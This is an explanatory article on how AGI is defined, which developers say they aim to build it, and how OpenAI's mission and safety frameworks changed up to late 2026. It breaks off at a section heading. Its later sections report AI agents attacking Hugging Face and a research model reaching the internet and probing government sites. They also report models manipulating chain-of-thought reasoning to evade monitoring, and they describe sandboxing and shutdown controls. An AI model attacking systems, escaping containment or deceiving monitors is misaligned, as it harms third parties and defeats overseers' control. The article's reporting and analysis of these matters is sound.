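# AI companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, and their stated strategies

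## What AGI means and which companies say they are building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one task or a small family of tasks, like a chess engine that can beat every grandmaster but do nothing else. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Researchers have not agreed on a technical definition of AGI or superintelligence, but several of the largest AI developers say they intend to build one or the other.

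Most of these developers work on large language models, programs trained first to predict text, using enormous amounts of it, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A frontier model is among the most capable models at the time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards the company must have at each level of model capability.

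Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that could do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this definition does not specify which tasks or which people, and the definitions now in use differ mostly on those two points.

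### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Such a system would do most paid work better than people, with little supervision. OpenAI does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether manual work counts.

Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be measured, but they also see problems with using it to define AGI. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. And a system earns nothing until someone deploys it, so law or custom could keep a fully capable system from ever qualifying. They would rather ask whether a system could replace human labour than whether it has done so. *AGI*, a short primer from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines AGI similarly, as AI that can take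 over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months. METR also lists cruder economic definitions, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. These are measurable, but they depend on markets and adoption as well as on the system's ability.

"Levels of AGI", a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposes a grid for classifying AI systems. One axis is performance, measured against adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, compares a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The other axis is generality, which separates narrow systems from general ones. A general system qualifies for a level when it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some.

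| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
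| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

Morris and colleagues call a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence. They consider level 2, "Competent AGI", the closest match to what most earlier writers, including Legg, meant by AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits better at level 4. They placed the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1, but those models are now long out of date.

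OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a scale separate from their grid, ranging from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, because a company can build a very capable system and still choose to keep a person in charge of it. They require AGI to be able to learn new tasks and recognise when to ask for help, but not to have a body or physical skills.

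The grid has no list of tasks or pass mark. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, probably below 100, but decline to name one. This makes a claim of AGI easier to refute than to confirm, since a critic only needs to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions, rates the scheme highly for its explicit treatment of generality and autonomy. Its main criticism is that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that certification still depends on the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

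Later work tries to supply the missing tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds to the levels a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, on the grounds that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and don't compare AI well with people. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and takes ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. These models are now old, but the method produces a score that other people can dispute.

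Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers another term altogether. Arena Magazine quotes his reason, the "sci-fi baggage and hype" around AGI and superintelligence, and retorts that his own alternative will sound like science fiction to almost everyone outside the field. The alternative is "powerful AI". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats a definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and it has several parts that must hold together:

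- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use every interface open to a person who works remotely, and does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
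- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

Amodei summarises powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fortune (2026) reported on the essay in January 2026 and highlighted his forecast that such systems might arrive within one or two years, though Amodei adds that they could also be considerably further out. A model with all the intellectual abilities on the list would not qualify if only a hundred copies could run, so the definition depends partly on data-centre capacity. The level of skill it requires is also closer to level 5 on Google DeepMind's grid than to level 2. "Powerful AI" is Anthropic's rough equivalent of AGI, but it overlaps with what others call superintelligence.

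Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess". The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him to that effect from a February 2026 summit in New Delhi, where he also proposed what he calls the Einstein test. It checks whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an interview excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he similarly asked whether a machine could have invented the board game Go, which machines can already play at world-champion level.

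The test measures originality, since a model cannot pass it by recalling a textbook. It would be awkward to run because testers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data. The written record before 1911 is also much smaller than a modern training set, so a model might fail for lack of data rather than lack of insight. Nearly every person would fail the test too. Hassabis measures machines against the best that a human brain has done, while Legg's older wording refers to what people can typically do. Passing would also be weak evidence of breadth, which is presumably why Hassabis asks separately for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks.

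Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he gave in the earlier interview.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition, so two executives who give different dates for AGI may be forecasting different events. Suppose a system does most paid work better than the people who now do it and runs for days without supervision, but never has a new scientific idea. It would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and probably reach at least level 2 on the grid, but it would fail Hassabis's Einstein test and fall short of Amodei's Nobel standard. Another system might rederive general relativity from the physics of 1911 but still need a person to direct every step of ordinary office work. It would pass Hassabis's test but not meet the charter's definition.

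### Which developers state the goal

The best evidence that a company aims to build AGI is its own wording in a charter, mission page, regulatory filing or statement signed by its head, because others can hold the company to it. Remarks in interviews are weaker evidence. Journalists' summaries and critics' accusations are weaker still, because the company did not choose the words and can disown them.

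*Who's Involved?*, by Anthony Aguirre, gathers many of the relevant quotations and presents nine companies as having explicitly stated that they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and his list dates from about early 2025. The evidence is uneven. For the Chinese developer Zhipu, Aguirre relies on a sentence in the South China Morning Post, and for Anthropic he concedes that its CEO, Dario Amodei, "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it".

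More recently, Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, published a letter on "personal superintelligence" in July 2025, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published an essay on "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. Google DeepMind's clearest recent statement is a September 2026 essay by Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, which launched a publishing platform called the DeepMind Institute. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the essay. Anthropic states its purpose on its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*.

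| Developer | Term | Wording | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | 2018; still online in August 2026 | OpenAI, charter |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | "a critical moment to ensure we build AGI safely" | September 2026 | Constantin, from the signed essay |
| Anthropic | Advanced AI; powerful AI | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Online in June 2026 | Anthropic, company page |
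| Meta | General intelligence; later personal superintelligence | "Our long term vision is to build general intelligence" | January 2024 | Aguirre, quoting Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | "humanist superintelligence" | November 2025 | Suleyman's essay |
| xAI | AGI | "The overarching goal of xAI is to build a good AGI" | July 2023 | Aguirre, quoting Elon Musk |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | June 2024 | Aguirre, quoting the company |
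| DeepSeek | AGI | "contribute to our shared AGI goals" | Early 2025 | Aguirre, quoting a GitHub post |
| Alibaba | AGI | "propel us closer to achieving AGI" | Early 2025 | Aguirre, quoting the company |
| Moonshot AI | AGI | No fixed formula | 2024 | Interviews with its founder, Yang Zhilin |
| Zhipu | AGI | "a pathway to achieving artificial general intelligence" | By early 2025 | Aguirre, quoting a newspaper |

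OpenAI makes the plainest commitment, promising in its charter to build AGI, although it has reworded its mission elsewhere. Google DeepMind's commitment is slightly less formal. The DeepMind Institute says its essays should not be taken as Google's official view, and the slogan on Google DeepMind's home page, "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", does not mention AGI. Still, two of the laboratory's founders signed a sentence in which "we" build AGI, which is hard to read as anything but a statement that the laboratory aims to build it.

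Anthropic does not clearly meet the standard. "Advanced AI" could mean almost any level of ability, and Amodei writes about powerful AI mostly as something that will arrive no matter who builds it. But Anthropic also says it aims to build frontier systems, so it differs from its rivals more in the goals it publicly commits to than in its daily work. xAI's statement was a spoken remark at the company's launch, so it is good evidence of the company's founding aim but weaker evidence of its plans in 2026.

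Among the newer or smaller efforts, money and famous founders can look like a stated goal when they are not one. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, described most of them as of October 2026:

- Reflection AI has the funds to grow, but its first open-weight model is far behind the leading models.
- Thinking Machines Lab has released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which score 25 and 26 on an index where the top five score between 54 and 58.
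- Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and has released nothing.
- AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion and has no public model.
- Discovery Loop, the new company of the former Google engineer Jeff Dean, states a narrower mission, to automate the experiments of machine-learning research.
- Amazon has had a research group with AGI in its name since 2023, which is a label on a department and no statement of what the company as a whole is for.

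Some AI developers do not aim to build AGI. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral AI, told The New York Times in 2024 that he does not believe in AGI.

### From dozens of small projects to a few large ones

The table covers only part of the field, and most of the companies in it entered the field within the past few years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, twice tried to count every active project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, most of them at universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

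The rise from 45 to 72 projects comes mostly from better searching. For the 2020 edition, the researchers added the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and tips from readers to their earlier search of journals, conference papers and websites. When they applied the wider method to 2017, they found 70 projects for that year, so the total barely changed over three years. In 2020, 57 of those 70 were still active, and there were 15 new ones.

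Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years. They recorded only goals that the project or its staff had stated outright, so very few companies in the data appear to seek profit. More than half of the projects said they aimed to benefit humanity, and most did no work on safety. Because the researchers searched mainly in English and used only public information, they treat their count of 72 projects as a minimum. They kept a separate list of projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little other evidence of it.

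Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to survey individually, and experts disagreed on whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all. The exclusion matters much more in hindsight because it makes the survey a poor guide to where the frontier models would come from, though the survey is still a good record of who used the AGI label in 2020.

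The four largest projects in 2020, each with about 50 or more full-time staff, were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate brains on computers. Both academic projects have since ended. Of the eleven developers in the table above, only OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) had a group on the list of 72. Alibaba and Zhipu existed but were not listed, and the other five companies had not yet started.

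Money has changed the field more than the number of projects has. According to Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025), US and Chinese technology companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and talent in the three years after ChatGPT's release, and AGI went from a fringe idea to a rallying cry. There may be as many small AGI projects as ever, but very few could pay for a frontier model, and Thinking Machines Lab's scores suggest that even a well-known newcomer can be far behind.

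### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

The terminology has also changed. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues built their survey around "AGI" partly because "superintelligence" was not a common term in research and development. By 2024 a company had put "superintelligence" in its name, and in 2025 Meta and Microsoft adopted the term for their programmes. Google DeepMind still writes about AGI.

One likely reason is that AGI now seems too near to serve as a long-term goal, so a company that wants a goal beyond its next few models has to name something further off. Constantin reports that by September 2026 Legg was telling the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, which nobody would have needed him to say in 2020. According to the launch essay he signed, current systems fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

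Companies use the newer word, "superintelligence", no more precisely than "AGI". Morris and colleagues define superintelligence, their level 5, as outperforming every human at a wide range of tasks, a claim that a tester could at least try to disprove. "Personal" describes who would have the technology and "humanist" describes whom it should serve, but neither adjective sets a level of ability. A company could therefore sell a product under either name long before building anything at level 5.

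## OpenAI's mission and how it was rewritten

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015. It has described its purpose in yearly tax filings, in its 2018 charter and in two statements that its leaders published in 2026. The aim of benefiting humanity appears in all of these texts, but several more specific promises appear in only some, including one to stop competing with a safer project that gets close to AGI.

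### The mission in the tax filings

American nonprofits must briefly describe their mission in their annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description when judging whether they still deserve their tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and compared them year by year.

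| Filing | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The goal is to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way seems likeliest to help "humanity as a whole", and OpenAI describes itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, and share its plans openly. |
| 2018 | Removes the passage about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing plans and capabilities |
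| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself, where before it wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 | Adds the word "safely" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence, that the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

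Willison points out that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety, and jokes that OpenAI can finally concentrate on financial returns. The edit is weaker evidence of a change in OpenAI's priorities than it looks, because OpenAI had opened its 2018 charter with nearly the same sentence and the form asks only for a brief description. The 2021 edit also brought the filing into line with the charter, in which OpenAI had already said that it would try to build AGI directly. But the charter also includes commitments on safety and conflicts of interest, and the filing now has none. This gives tax officials much less to check OpenAI's conduct against than they had in 2016.

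### The charter and its stop-and-assist clause

In the charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefits everyone. It expects to publish less of its research over time because of safety and security concerns.

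OpenAI's most unusual commitment was to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

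The clause is in tension with another part of the charter, in which OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would give it too little influence. A company that needs to lead to do good will find it hard to decide that it is time to give way. The clause also leaves that decision to OpenAI, which would have to judge both how close the rival was to building AGI and whether the rival's values were good enough.

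By 2026 the two-year condition no longer looked remote. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both thought that AGI, as each defined it, might be about two years away. Both companies publish safety frameworks and say they take the risks seriously. OpenAI has kept competing with them. It could defend this under the charter by disputing the forecasts, or by arguing that neither rival will reach AGI first, since the clause applies only to a project that is ahead of OpenAI.

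The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 and has no expiry date, but it is less clear whether it still binds the company. When OpenAI created a commercial arm in 2019, it told investors that obligations to the charter came before their returns, which gave the document some contractual force. OpenAI has since restructured that arm, and the charter gives no outsider the right to invoke the clause and names nobody to settle a dispute about it. It is probably best to treat the clause as a public promise that OpenAI has not withdrawn but that would be hard to enforce.

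### The principles and the plan of 2026

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Two months later, he and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which divides OpenAI's history into three phases. In this account, the company first did research towards AGI, then became a product company as well, and now wants to make advanced AI abundant, cheap and easy enough for every person and organisation to use.

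| Promise | OpenAI, charter, 2018 | Altman, April 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and assist it | Yes | No, but expects to work with other AGI efforts at times before going further | No, but wants an international body that could slow development |
| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | Yes | No | No |
| Minimise conflicts of interest | Yes | No | No |
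| Count the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others succeed | Yes | No | No |
| Work on safety and alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes, with AI systems helping the researchers |
| Keep power from becoming concentrated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give everyone access to advanced AI | Promises benefits for all, not access | Yes | Yes, as "a personal AGI" |

Most of the promises that OpenAI dropped would limit its own conduct. Stop-and-assist would mean giving up the race, and a duty to minimise conflicts of interest could rule out some deals. The commitments that replaced them concern what OpenAI will provide and what it would like governments to do. Altman comes closest to the old stop-and-assist clause when he says he expects periods when developers must solve serious safety problems together "before proceeding further with our work". But this would require several parties to cooperate, and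 he gives no condition under which OpenAI would have to begin.

He also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. He does not mention the stop-and-assist clause or explain its absence.

OpenAI's idea of a good outcome has also changed. In 2018 its main concern was who would build AGI safely, and it could in theory accept someone else doing so. By 2026 its main concern is who will hold power once AGI exists. Altman describes two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which that control is spread among people. He wants the second, so he favours giving capable AI to as many people as possible, which makes OpenAI's products a means of achieving its mission.

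This argument has a gap, because wide access spreads a model's usefulness much further than it spreads control. Hundreds of millions of people can use a model that one company trains, runs and can change or switch off. Altman partly allows for this when he writes that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone and that democratic processes should play a part.

### From public releases to an automated AI researcher

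OpenAI's stated strategy starts with iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps so that the company and society can learn from each before the next. This lets people find uses and faults that a laboratory would miss, and gives institutions time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 in full because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that a "misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

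Wide access to AI follows from this, and it requires an enormous amount of computing. Altman admits that buying so much computing looks odd while OpenAI's revenue is relatively small. He says the purchases, the data centres around the world and OpenAI's efforts to make more of its own technology are meant to lower the cost of AI until everyone can have plenty of it. The plan depends on revenue or investment eventually paying for the computing, which gives OpenAI a strong commercial reason to keep releasing better models.

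The June plan has three goals:

- Build an automated AI researcher, a system that can do a growing share of AI research while people can still direct it and hold it to account.
- Accelerate the economy through scientific progress and higher productivity, and share the gains widely.
- Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems that do AI research to set the pace of AI progress within a few years. They also consider alignment so difficult that human researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas and find mistakes. Automated research is therefore supposed to speed up alignment work as well as the progress that makes AI more dangerous. The end point of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human help.

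OpenAI had set dates for this work before the June plan. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki described the second target more cautiously, writing that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research together with its staff. That would be much easier to achieve than building a system that works largely by itself.

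On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, by its own measurements. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a research intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The supporting figures come from its own research organisation in the summer of 2026:

- For each working day of a human researcher, AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.
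- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active researcher was higher than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

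These figures are clearer evidence of heavy use than of research ability. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune report, describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total. OpenAI also notes that its computing supply has grown a lot since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without better agents. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. All this fits the description of an intern, though the detailed figure on interventions covers tasks of a few hours and the definition includes tasks of a few days.

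OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the March 2028 target. It also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that safety research may not keep up.

### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

OpenAI first presented the idea of an automated researcher before the 2025 livestream, as a safety project. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

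This was the most concrete link OpenAI had made between its mission and its research budget, and it lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

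More people who worked on long-term AI risks left OpenAI during the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in the spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 of roughly 30 staff who worked on AGI safety remained. This is one former employee's estimate and depends on whom he included. Leike's complaint and Fortune's report about the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised are stronger evidence, because they support each other.

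OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and it has bought far more since. Even if it had kept the pledge in full, that amount would be a small share of its computing in 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a separate figure of 20%, its estimate of the computing needed to monitor models for bad behaviour relative to the computing used to run those models. Neither that post nor the September account of research acceleration gives the share of OpenAI's total computing or staff devoted to alignment. The September figures also combine safety research with all other research, so they don't show how much of the agents' effort goes towards alignment, the problem that OpenAI gives as a main reason for automating research.

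### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has kept its other main safety commitment, the Preparedness Framework, but has revised it. OpenAI (2023) described its work on the framework in an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. A revision in April 2025 left the framework with two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from releasing a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. A model that capable could do damage without being released, through theft or through its own actions.

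OpenAI staff write a capabilities report on whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also write a safeguards report, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says covers how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads both reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. So OpenAI measures the risk, sets the standard for reducing it and decides whether it has met that standard. An outsider can check that the company followed the procedure but would have trouble showing that OpenAI was too generous in judging a risk "sufficiently" reduced.

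*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the 2025 revision also added an exception that lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The article also reports accusations that OpenAI had lowered its standards to release models faster and had been late with reports on its safety testing.

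OpenAI's charter calls for it to stop competing if a careful rival comes close to building AGI. The revised framework allows OpenAI to consider doing less on safety if a rival behaves carelessly. The two provisions cover different situations and do not contradict each other, but the newer one is much easier to use because it does not require OpenAI to leave the race.

Some of OpenAI's safety practices are now also subject to law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's rules for frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

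### The pauses of 2026

Astra, a model OpenAI was developing in the summer of 2026, was the first real test of the Critical threshold. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

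OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident from July, in which its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, it paused reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training that rewards good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It also said it needed an approach to safety that went beyond the current framework.

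Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman's reason for the pause, which was that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The pause delayed OpenAI's work on its most advanced models, so it is better evidence of commitment than any mission statement.

Its effect on research as a whole was smaller. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week after the restrictions of 7 August. Computing for its other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that computing will naturally move to other uses when new controls restrict one. A limit on a single model may therefore do little to slow the company, even if it slows work on that model considerably, unless OpenAI decides in advance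 where the freed capacity should go.

In early September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* confirms that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the protections.

OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, when it stopped training its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it in the headline to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training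 with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training.

While the pause was still in effect, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, which gives a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

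OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, turned much of this into rules for three stages:

1. During research, frontier models train without live internet access inside sealed computing environments. OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the seals for weaknesses.
2. Before staff can use a model in their work, OpenAI reviews it and tests its alignment. It then monitors the model closely.
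3. Before the public can use it, there is another review, with safeguards against misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model.

At OpenAI, a central system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That does not include the time it takes to notice a problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the activity.

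### Deployment as a safety method

There is decent evidence that safety lost ground at OpenAI in the period up to 2025. The company removed safety from its tax filing, by several accounts failed to provide the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team, lost both of that team's leaders, and allowed itself to relax its framework if a rival did. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported more resignations and warnings from former researchers in September 2026.

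OpenAI generally replies that releasing products is part of how it makes AI safe. Altman argues that society needs time to encounter, understand and adapt to each level of capability, and that this cannot happen inside a laboratory. If OpenAI had kept its models private until it had something close to AGI, governments and the public would have encountered the technology all at once. Releases also expose models to more users, and more attackers, than any internal test could.

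The reply works best when mistakes are small and OpenAI can correct them before the next release. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so it is a poor guide to a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. A company can learn from a bad chatbot answer and fix the model, but it may not get a similar chance after a successful attack on critical infrastructure.

OpenAI also learns little from deployment about dangers that arise before a release. The incidents behind both pauses in 2026 involved models in research or testing, so customers could not have found those problems first. Altman says iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and the changes since August have mostly concerned training and internal use. These changes are the strongest evidence against the charge that OpenAI has simply abandoned safety, although most of them came after something had gone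 wrong.

Pachocki himself made some of the critics' arguments in *An Alien Mind*, a September 2026 essay that Kahn summarises. One of OpenAI's main ways to check its models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki wrote that this method was becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate what they write or complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning down. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

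He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences, including against other AI systems. Kahn calls this circular, since the answer to powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. The argument is not quite circular if a model that OpenAI can already control is good enough to improve the defences against the next one. But it fails once the model needed for defence is itself too dangerous to train, and Pachocki's own doubts about monitoring suggest that OpenAI might recognise this too late.

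OpenAI has since said more plainly that it would stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, writes that OpenAI will slow or halt any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and that it should put safety standards ahead of capability growth when it cannot have both. He wants governments to make such standards mandatory. Siddiqui reports that Altman also told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but adds that agreement could be difficult to reach. A joint pause would require OpenAI's competitors to stop too, whereas in the 2018 charter OpenAI promised that it alone would stop competing if a safer project was about to succeed.

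## OpenAI's AGI goal in contracts, in court and at a product launch

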